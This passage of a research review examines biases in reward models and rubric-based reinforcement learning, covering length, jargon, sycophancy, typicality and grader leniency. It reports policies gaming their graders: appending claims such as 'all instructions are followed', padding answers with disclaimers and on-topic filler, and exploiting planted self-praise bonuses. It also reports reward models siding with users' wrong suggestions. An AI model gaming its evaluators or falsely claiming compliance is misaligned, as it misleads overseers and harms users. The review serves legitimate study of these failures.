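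Lists are formulaic, but preferring them in these pairs does not put worse answers ahead of better ones by the annotators' standards. The prompts were single-sentence questions that people had asked chatbots, and a list is often a convenient way to answer those. The result provides little evidence about essays, where turning an argument into bullet points can hide how one point leads to another.

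People do not always prefer more formatting. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test set from real votes on pairs of chatbot answers. In each pair, people rejected the answer that was at least 1.3 times longer and had at least as much Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type. A reward model that favoured long, heavily formatted answers would fail on all of these pairs. Because the set mixes length with every kind of formatting, it cannot show the effect of bold type alone. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) separates formatting features more finely and treats a preference for many paragraphs as a bias distinct from length.

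### Jargon and vagueness

People rarely chose the version with more jargon, but the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time, more than twice as often. In the Skywork training data, when only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. The reward models' rate is no higher than that, so they may have learned the pattern in the data quite faithfully. Jargon in ordinary answers probably comes with expert knowledge, but the rewrites added only the jargon. Another possible reason for the difference, according to Bharadwaj and colleagues, is that annotators notice a feature more when little else differs between two answers.

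The preference for vagueness seems more like something training added. Vagueness was related to people's choices in about the same way in the training data and the rewritten pairs, yet the reward models usually preferred the vague version. In the published example, the question is about how researchers have studied generating clarification questions. The specific answer discusses particular kinds of model and training data, while the vague one touches briefly on headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications".

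But that vague answer is also laid out under labelled points, so the reward models may have responded partly to its structure. The test would be stronger if both versions had the same layout and the judges were independent of the study.

A preference for vague answers does not extend to answers that admit doubt. When Fein, Lamparth and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. A broad, confident overview can therefore avoid the penalty for hedging while making few specific claims.

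### Agreement with the user

In the rewritten pairs, GPT-4o made answers more agreeable by validating the user's opinion and echoing their language, without going "over the top". People chose the agreeable version about half the time and agreed little with one another, so they showed no clear shared preference for a reward model to learn. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but the off-the-shelf language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as graders chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

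Favouring answers that agree with a mistaken user is a more serious problem than favouring a friendly tone. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested for this by taking questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer, then adding a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models switched to the user's wrong answer on 24% to 63% of questions. The DeBERTa model did worst, but one of the newer models reached 58%. That newer model also favoured the user's suggestion 99.6% of the time when it was correct, so it seems to have learned to give the user's opinion great weight.

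No people judged these questions, so the experiment cannot show whether annotators would have made the same mistake. Annotators who didn't know the answer might have. A user's suggestion is also useful evidence in many conversations, so this bias is hard to distinguish from sensibly taking the suggestion into account.

### Typical phrasing

The closest match to the complaint about formulaic outputs is an argument by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*. Drawing on psychological research, they say that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge easily processed text as truer and better. Annotators would then favour conventional answers even when these are no more useful than the alternatives. They call this typicality bias and write the reward as

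$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, assigns to the answer, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is positive, the more predictable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

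They estimated $\alpha$ using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and an increase of one standard deviation in predictability raised the odds of the higher rating by 42% to 47%.

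This is good evidence that raters favour predictable answers, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and confusing prose is usually less predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, so some of $\alpha$ may reflect a reasonable preference for clear writing. A second check in *Verbalized Sampling* has the same problem. Five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, but these pairs were not matched even for correctness, and GPT-4 labelled one of the four datasets.

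If the bias is real, training can magnify it. Developers usually train a policy to maximise reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. With the reward above, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x, y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If $\gamma$ is 2, the policy squares these and rescales them, giving about 66%, 24% and 11%. If $\gamma$ is 5, the most typical joke takes 92%. The jokes were tied on quality, so typicality decided between them. (The HelpSteer estimates can't go straight into this formula, because they use average log-probability per token, or word fragment, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.)

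Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. A perfectly accurate reward model wouldn't prevent it, since the preference for typical answers, or typicality bias, would come from the annotators. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that mode collapse is not guaranteed, and that some models are more diverse than the data they are meant to match. It also reports that most of the narrowing happens in some models while they imitate example answers, and in others later, when they learn from preferences. Typicality bias can explain only the narrowing that happens during preference learning.

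Telling the same joke every time is a narrower problem than formulaic writing, which reuses a pattern across many prompts. If raters prefer predictable wording, that could plausibly cause both, but the HelpSteer test measured only raters' choices between answers to the same prompt.

Neither check used a trained reward model, so they cannot show whether reward models exaggerate the taste. In related work, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, though they reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Some of these correlations were negative, so a reward model may penalise one language model's style and reward another's.

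### A reward model trained on forum votes

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) found in *LitBench* that small reward models could learn to judge fiction fairly well, even though it ought to be a hard case because a story can be competent but dull. The stories came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts and readers vote for those they like. After training on 43,827 pairs of stories, the best reward model picked the one with more votes in 78% of 2,480 test pairs. The best model grader not trained on these pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 73%.

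Length bias came partly from the choice of training pairs, and developers could avoid much of it without changing the training method. The researchers kept only pairs in which the winning story had clearly more votes and was posted later, so that it had not won by being visible for longer. The winner was the longer story in 65.25% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. When they skipped this step, a small reward model reached only 70% accuracy and strongly preferred longer stories.

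Forum voters also seem to have favoured something other than neatness. In the 50 pairs the researchers read, winning stories often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while many losing ones were dry or confusing. Grammatical errors did not generally distinguish the losing stories from the winning ones.

The votes measure popularity with the readers of one forum. Fein, Russo and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes can also depend on social motives. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male and educated. The trained models learned from tens of thousands of examples of that forum's taste, whereas Claude had only a prompt, so some of the five-point lead comes from familiarity with the audience.

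The researchers tested whether the reward model's rankings matched other readers' preferences. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 crowd-workers to compare the stories the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The crowd-workers preferred the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked one 41%. Claude's choices did no better than chance. The reward model had learned something that other readers value, but the margin is small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories, and the crowd-workers were lay readers, whose taste may differ from that of experts.

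LitBench is evidence against the idea that reward models can learn only surface features, but it does not show what would happen if a policy were trained on these scores. A twist ending is surprising when one writer in ten uses it, but a policy trained to maximise votes might put one in every story, which would make the twists predictable.

### How far debiasing helps

For reward models, the evidence supports the first premise of the charge, that scores depend on features that can occur without quality. Almost all of the models' preference for lists comes from the human annotators. In the pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the models' preferences exceeded human preferences most for length, jargon and vagueness. Across all five features, the share of pairs in which the models preferred the response with the added feature differed from the human share by an average of 20.5 percentage points,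 a rough measure of how much the models exaggerate the features' appeal.

The same researchers roughly halved that gap, to 10.0 points, with additional training. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the other answer. This added examples of answers that had the feature but lacked the quality, which were missing from the ten pairs in the invented example. Overall accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of the test, hardly changed.

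Disagreement with people on individual pairs fell less, from an average of 39.4% to 32.5%. The drop was clear only for vagueness (22.7 points) and jargon (17.0 points). Disagreement rose slightly for lists and agreement with the user, but these changes and the one for length could be chance. The training had pushed the models away from features they had not overvalued, so removing a bias did not necessarily make the models match people's preferences better.

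Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tried a correction that needs no retraining. They compared a reward model's internal representations of padded and concise answers, found the direction in which these differed on average, and removed the component along that direction before the model computed a score. When a reward model then chose among 64 answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Similar corrections reduced the penalty for hedging, but none fixed agreement with mistaken users without also reducing useful agreement.

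These tests use existing answers, but a policy in training produces new ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem. Because the large model defined what counted as good, the experiment could measure errors the smaller models added, but not bias in human judgement itself.

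Gao and colleagues kept each reward model fixed during optimisation, while Lamparth and colleagues studied what happens when developers correct one bias and train again. They trained a small Llama model against a recent reward model, with a penalty for each token in the answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Confidence and accuracy did not change in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused both problems.

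They also reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases from preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. They prove mathematically that scores on a fixed set of test answers can't provide that evidence, because the new bias may appear only in answers that a policy learns to write from the corrected reward model. They recommend optimising at least two different policies against that model and checking their answers for correctness and for changes in length, confidence and agreement with the user.

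## How a rubric score can rise while answers get worse

Gunjal and colleagues proposed rubrics partly as a remedy for biases like these. A criterion such as "names the drug's main side effects" leaves less room for bias toward length or lists than a single preference score does. But training on rubric scores can still go wrong if the model grader credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or if it applies every criterion correctly but the rubric leaves out much of what makes an answer good.

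Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for both failures. They used one grader to train a policy and three stronger ones to check its answers, first with the rubric and then without it.

### One grader for training, three for checking

The main model the researchers trained was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. They used the same kind of training loop and weighted sum as Gunjal and colleagues.

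Each subject had two training runs that differed only in the grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model of the kind developers often use for this job, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. The checking panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each from a different developer. On the policy's answers before training, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. The weak grader agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and its errors were mostly lenient. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts gave credit where the panel did not, and 4.4% did the reverse.

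The panel members are language models too, so they may share blind spots with the graders. To check this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel members and the graders with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as met or not met. They used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to both kinds of verdict and is 100 for perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak grader scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the strong grader scored 80.2 and 80.1, within the panel's range. So when the panel rejects a credit that the strong grader gave, there is little reason from this comparison to assume that the panel is right. The answers came from older GPT-4 models, so the test doesn't measure how well any of the graders cope with a policy trained against one of them for weeks of computing time.

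### Credit that the panel rejects

To follow the grader's errors through training, Mahmoud and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 25 steps and had each copy answer the same 300 test questions in its subject. A criterion is newly credited when the training grader accepts it in the current copy's answer but rejected it in the previous copy's. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

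$$E_t = \frac{\sum_i w_i N_{i,t} J_{i,t}}{\sum_i w_i N_{i,t}}$$

Here $N_{i,t}$ is 1 if criterion $i$ is newly credited at checkpoint $t$, and $J_{i,t}$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the grader newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%. A criterion that two members reject and one accepts doesn't count as rejected, so the measure is conservative. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tests a fix, tracks a similar quantity with a single stronger grader.

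With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel judged most newly credited criteria not to have been met at all. With the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

Part of the rise may come from how it is measured. A policy words its answers differently each time, so it gains or loses credit on some criteria by chance. Once the policy stops making real gains, these chance credits make up a larger share of the new credits, and a lenient grader will have given many of them wrongly.

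The panel's own rubric scores are easier to interpret. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel scored the policy at 0.25 before training, 0.38 at step 250 and 0.36 at step 450, although the training grader's score was still near its highest at the end. The pattern was similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

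Mahmoud and colleagues ran each combination of subject and grader only once, so luck could account for some of the difference between the weak and strong runs. They did repeat the medical run with the weak grader on two larger versions of the policy, with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. For all three policies, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Luck and the policy's small size are therefore less likely to explain the weak grader's results, although even the largest policy is probably small compared with the models behind leading chatbots.

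They also found a way to notice the problem without a panel. The policy writes ten answers to a question with the rubric in view, and the researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

Each $\ell$ is the answer's average log-probability per token. Mahmoud and colleagues call the difference the self-internalisation gap. A gap near zero means that the policy would write such an answer almost as readily without seeing the criteria. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. In both runs with the weak grader, it stopped closing partway through training, at about the point where the panel's score peaked. The training grader's score did not indicate that peak.

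In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained medical policy a score of 0.75 when the policy could see the criteria, about twice the best score that any copy in the weak-grader run reached without them. Much of that difference is unsurprising, because a criterion that names a fact to include also gives the policy that fact. But the result shows that the untrained policy could already write most of what the rubrics required.

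### Three ways to credit a missing claim

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader had credited a criterion and the whole panel had rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the grader's and the panel's explanations and wrote a sentence on what had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types.

One of the medical criteria shows how the types differ. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The answers in this table are invented:

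| Grader's error | Share of cases | Answer that might wrongly earn the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy." |
| Treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | "Haemoglobin levels often fall in a healthy pregnancy, even though the body makes more red cells." |
| Matches the topic or a related idea instead of the claim | 29.4% | "Pregnancy changes the blood in several important ways." |

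The first answer leaves out the dilution. The second doesn't state the missing claim, but a reader who knows some physiology could work it out. The third is on topic but contains almost no information. It is the only one that fits the complaint about formulaic text, because its sentence would work just as well with "kidneys" in place of "blood". The grader checked only the broad topic in 21.1% of all cases. Many of the others look more like leniency towards an incomplete answer than credit for an empty one.

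The grader's instructions explicitly prohibited the first error by telling it to refuse credit if any part of a criterion was unmet. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that rubric checking has general weak points. However, they asked GPT-5.4 only which requirement the grader had failed to enforce, so their analysis couldn't show what in the answer had led the grader to give credit, such as a confident tone or a tidy heading.

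*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a more basic test of whether a grader responds to the criterion at all. A model grader judged answers to 1,000 HealthBench conversations, first against the original criterion and then against one with the opposite meaning. The verdict should usually have reversed, but it stayed the same for 83.2% of the answers by a Gemma model and 67.8% of those by a Llama model. Some unchanged verdicts could be right, since an answer that never mentions aspirin meets neither "recommends aspirin" nor "advises against aspirin". Still, the figures are high enough to suggest that the grader was often judging something other than the criterion, much as human markers sometimes fill in a grid to match their overall impression.

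### Answers that claim to be good

A policy can also raise its score by stating that its answer meets the requirements. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. In early experiments, the model began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the grader into giving high scores.

In one example, a teacher asks for five number jokes for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. The policy follows each joke with a bracketed note explaining which requirements it meets. It then adds a paragraph vouching for the whole set, revises one joke and starts again from the beginning. The notes are a clear case of surface compliance because they address only the grader's checklist and are useless to the teacher.

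Another prompt asks for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed party with only five exclamation marks. A policy trained with an ordinary model grader wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation marks and then rewrote it several times. He and colleagues contrast this with the clean invitation from a policy whose grader they had trained on human experts' verdicts. The clean version is easier to use, but it contains ten exclamation marks, so the policy trained with the better grader still didn't follow the instruction.

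Their grader gave a reward of 1 if an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so adding up criteria can't have caused this failure. The failure went away when they added one criterion against self-evaluation and similar artefacts, and another requiring a complete answer.

He and colleagues illustrate the behaviour without counting it, but *OPD Before RL* (2026) gives figures for a different policy. As training went on, that policy's answers increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when they lacked the explanation or derivation the question asked for. After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers. The average rubric score across all 4,096 was 0.83, and for 41.2% of prompts all eight answers received full marks, so the score could no longer be used to rank them. A phrase search doesn't assess the rest of an answer, so the number of hollow answers may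 be well below 3,082.

### Planting a bias in the grader

Researchers who discover a grader's weakness after training can't easily tell how the policy came to exploit it or how much harm this did. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding known biases to the reward. Their system, CHERRL, uses an ordinary rubric grader and a second grader that checks for one chosen feature. The policy receives the rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the feature appears. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when the policy starts optimising for the bonus.

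The researchers tested a bonus for each of four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed output format. They tested each bonus in one run on general instructions and one on medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept climbing while the ordinary rubric score levelled off or fell. In the other two, which rewarded blessings in general instructions and the fixed format in medical answers, the policy never learned to exploit the bonus, perhaps because it hardly ever produced the rewarded feature by chance.

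In the other six runs, the policy learned to exploit some features sooner than others. It began exploiting the bonus for blessings in medical answers at step 68, but the one for self-praise only at step 460. Wang and colleagues measured whether good answers had each feature more often than poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, using an odds ratio in which 1 means no association. The ratio was 1.02 for blessings and 0.57 for self-praise, and within each set of questions the policy exploited features with higher ratios sooner. Their explanation is that training rewards good answers from the start, so any feature that tends to accompany them becomes more common too. This is close to how a reward model comes to favour length, though the evidence comes from only six runs.

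Habits spread faster when they were easier for the policy to produce. When the researchers asked the policy for each feature, it produced the words, blessings and self-praise in at least 95% of attempts, but the fixed format in only 66%. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly once the policy had discovered the bonus. This is some of the most direct evidence for the third premise of the charge, that optimisation supplies features that are easy to produce.

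Besides damaging style, exploiting a planted bias led to lower benchmark scores than training without one. On IFBench, a test of instruction-following, the untrained policy scored 31.7 and the policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, while the three policies that had exploited a bias scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 42.8, the policy trained without a bias scored 47.4, and the policy that had learned self-praise scored 36.1. The other two medical policies improved on the untrained one, but by less than the policy trained without a bias did.

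All of these results depend on biases that the researchers chose and made large. CHERRL shows what a policy does if its grader favours self-praise, but it does not show how often real graders do. The policy was also very small, with 4 billion parameters, and the "clean" score used to measure quality came from a model grader too.

### When removing the rubric reverses the verdict

The second failure can happen even when the grader makes no mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for it in the medical run with the strong grader, where the training grader and the panel had largely agreed. The panel of three models compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

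There were 432 prompts on which both kinds of judging produced a majority winner. On 304 of them, the panel chose the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained one without it. The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
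| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

(Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the changes before rounding.)

Overall ratings fell in all four runs, but they fell less with the strong grader. In science, they fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and by 0.31 with the strong one.

The second kind of judging, which Mahmoud and colleagues call "rubric-free", also used criteria. The judges' instructions listed the first five qualities in the table and described what each score meant. Padding counted against an answer under both conciseness and relevance. Judges also had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The comparison is therefore between a detailed rubric for each question and a short general one that favours brevity. The trained policy's answers had grown from about 2,100 characters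 to about 5,800, so the judges were likely from the start to prefer the untrained model.

The fall in factual correctness is also hard to interpret because the scale counted errors. An answer got 1 point for five or more false claims and 5 points for one or two minor ones, so an answer twice as long with the same proportion of errors would score lower. When the researchers analysed individual claims separately, they found that the number of incorrect ones rose during training. But as a policy met more of the criteria for including things, the proportion of its claims that were wrong showed almost no tendency to change. The longer answers may still be worse for a patient because they contain more false claims, even if each claim is no more likely to be false.

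Other evidence suggests the reversal isn't limited to these instructions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that a judge shown no rubric preferred the untrained model to one trained on rubrics, although the paper attributes this more to adding up the criteria than to what they leave out. Neither comparison used human readers, so the fourth premise of the charge still needs evidence from people.

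### What the rubrics paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics had too many criteria for what an answer should include and too few for what it should avoid. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts into types. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

The imbalance is hard to avoid because a person or model has to write the rubric before seeing the answers. For a question about a child's fever, the writer can list the six or seven things a good answer should mention, but can't anticipate every way an answer might go wrong. It might give the wrong dose, invent a study, alarm the parent needlessly or digress into advice about teething.

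A general criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" would cover many of these faults, but the grader would have to check every claim independently instead of looking for one named item. And because the verdict is yes or no, only the first error lowers the score. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, one of which forbids errors. An answer that already contains an error has lost those 5 percentage points. If the policy then adds three more claims, two of them false and one matching another criterion, the score rises by 5 percentage points.

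The training results show which criteria the policy learned to meet. Its score rose by 13.5 points out of 100, from 29.2 to 42.7. The last column of this table shows how much each type of criterion contributed to that rise, calculated as the type's weight multiplied by the change in how often the answers met it.

| Type of criterion | Weight | Met before training | Met after training | Points added |
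|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
| Lists required items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| Has a suitable style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| Is verifiably correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.1 |
| Avoids something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

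Disclaimers carried a twelfth of the rubric's weight but accounted for more than a fifth of the gain in score. They are also very formulaic, since "consult a healthcare provider" fits almost any medical question. Scores for mentioning a topic, another easy task, rose a good deal too. The policy therefore improved disproportionately on the easy items, which is consistent with the charge.

But specific facts contributed the most, and these are the opposite of formulaic. The sentence about plasma volume, for example, would fit very few other questions. The trained policy's answers seem to have been overstuffed rather than empty. This made some of them worse, at least by the panel's general standards, so the complaint about formulaic text describes only part of what went wrong.

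Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational. For a given prompt, copies of the policy that met more presence criteria also wrote longer answers (a correlation of 0.53) and made more claims (0.44), while absence criteria showed no such link. But the presence score, length and number of claims all rose during training, so they would correlate even if none affected the others. Testing the explanation would require training policies on rubrics that differ only in their balance of presence and absence criteria.

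HealthBench doesn't offer that comparison, even though its rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on absence criteria. When the same trained policy answered HealthBench questions, its overall rating without the rubric fell by only 0.24 points, and Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller effect is consistent with the more balanced rubrics. But the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave these ratings didn't see them, so the rubrics can't have softened the fall. A more likely reason is that the policy's answers grew less on these questions, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8 times.

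### Damaging and padding finished answers

Researchers can check what a rubric score responds to, without training anything, by altering finished answers and grading them again. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026), in *RubricRobustness*, did this with HealthBench and WildBench, a set of general questions. They reversed the meaning of statements, deleted sentences at random or added irrelevant ones, increasing the damage step by step.

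Reversing statements lowered the scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. A grader that only looked for headings and topic words would have missed many of these reversals, so the result is evidence against the strongest version of the second premise. Padding had much less effect. Sharma and colleagues often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by even a quarter. They treat this as a fault in the benchmarks, and for a reader it surely is one. But the grader may have applied its criteria correctly, because adding an irrelevant paragraph doesn't remove the facts that a presence criterion requires.

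*RubricAtlas* (2026) describes a similar experiment on 30 research reports written by AI agents. Deleting everything that answered one of the rubric's questions cut the score for that question from 0.64 to 0.21 with one model grader and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. Scores on questions that shared none of the deleted text hardly changed, which suggests that the graders were responding to the missing analysis rather than just to the shorter length. Adding 40% more text about an unrelated subject, or duplicating paragraphs, did not detectably raise scores, though with so few reports the test could rule out only gains of more than about 3 points.

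In these tests, irrelevant padding changes the score little, so a policy has no strong reason to produce it. The answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run instead grew by adding on-topic facts, lists and warnings, some of which matched a criterion. A benchmark could pass a padding test like these and still reward on-topic additions.

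## Adding up criteria compared with judging the whole

A weighted sum allows compensation, in which an answer earns enough points from on-topic additions to make up for lacking something essential. This can happen even when the grader judges every criterion correctly.

### How easy criteria make up for a missed one

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever, and a rubric grades the answers on ten equally weighted criteria. Three are about triage (how urgently the baby needs care and where to go), three are about tests a doctor might run, and four are about care at home. Answer A meets all three triage criteria and one home-care criterion. Answer B misses one triage criterion but does better on the rest.

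| Answer | Triage (3) | Tests (3) | Home care (4) | Weighted sum | Complete groups only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 0 |

B's total score is much higher. But if B leaves out "a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent care", the parent would be much safer with A. The points B earns for tips about fluids and clothing make up for the omission in the total.

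The last column uses a different rule. A group of criteria earns its whole weight if the answer meets all of them, and nothing otherwise:

$$R_{\text{grouped}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} v_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $G_k$ is a group, $W_k$ is the total weight of its criteria, and $v_i$ is the verdict on criterion $i$. A completes only the triage group, which is worth 0.3, and B completes none.

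This rule can also go wrong. If the triage criterion that B missed was trivial, B may be the better answer, and a score of 0 makes no sense. The rule suits groups in which every criterion is essential, and somebody has to decide which criteria are essential.

Grouping also changes how much a policy gains from learning to meet one more criterion. The gain is always 0.1 under the sum, but under grouping it depends on how often the policy meets the other criteria in the group. If a policy already meets each of the other two triage criteria 90% of the time, independently, then learning to meet the third adds 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.24, to its expected score. If it meets each of the others only 20% of the time, the gain is about 0.01. Grouping therefore gives little reward for meeting an easy criterion in isolation, but it also gives little reward for early progress on a group that the policy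 mostly fails.

Giving the essential criteria more weight can also help, though the weight may have to be very large. In this example, A outscores B only when each triage criterion counts more than four times as much as any other.

A developer can also leave the weighting of criteria to the grader. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and they call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. A holistic grader can give a low rating to an answer with bad triage, even if its home-care tips are good. However, Chen and colleagues object that a single holistic score doesn't show which aspects of an answer are strong or weak.

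### One set of criteria, three kinds of reward

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares these rewards directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions from RubricHub, using the same criteria each time but turning them into a reward in different ways. The rubrics typically had 20 to 30 criteria. One language model graded answers during training, and another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, evaluated the finished models. The researchers ran each main version three times with different random seeds.

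They evaluated the policies on HealthBench in two ways. Rubric coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that practising physicians wrote and that the policies never trained on. Only about two of these apply to each conversation, and they measure whether the answer makes the right decision for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

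| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
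| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by 28.1 points. One user in the test set wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters, and the evaluating model graded the reply as failing both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One criterion is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

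For the grouped version, a language model sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, and the training grader applied the all-or-nothing rule. This recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points without rewording any criterion. Scoring the whole list at once recovered 10.7. Both versions also had higher coverage than the weighted sum, so their gains in appropriateness did not come from the policy learning less.

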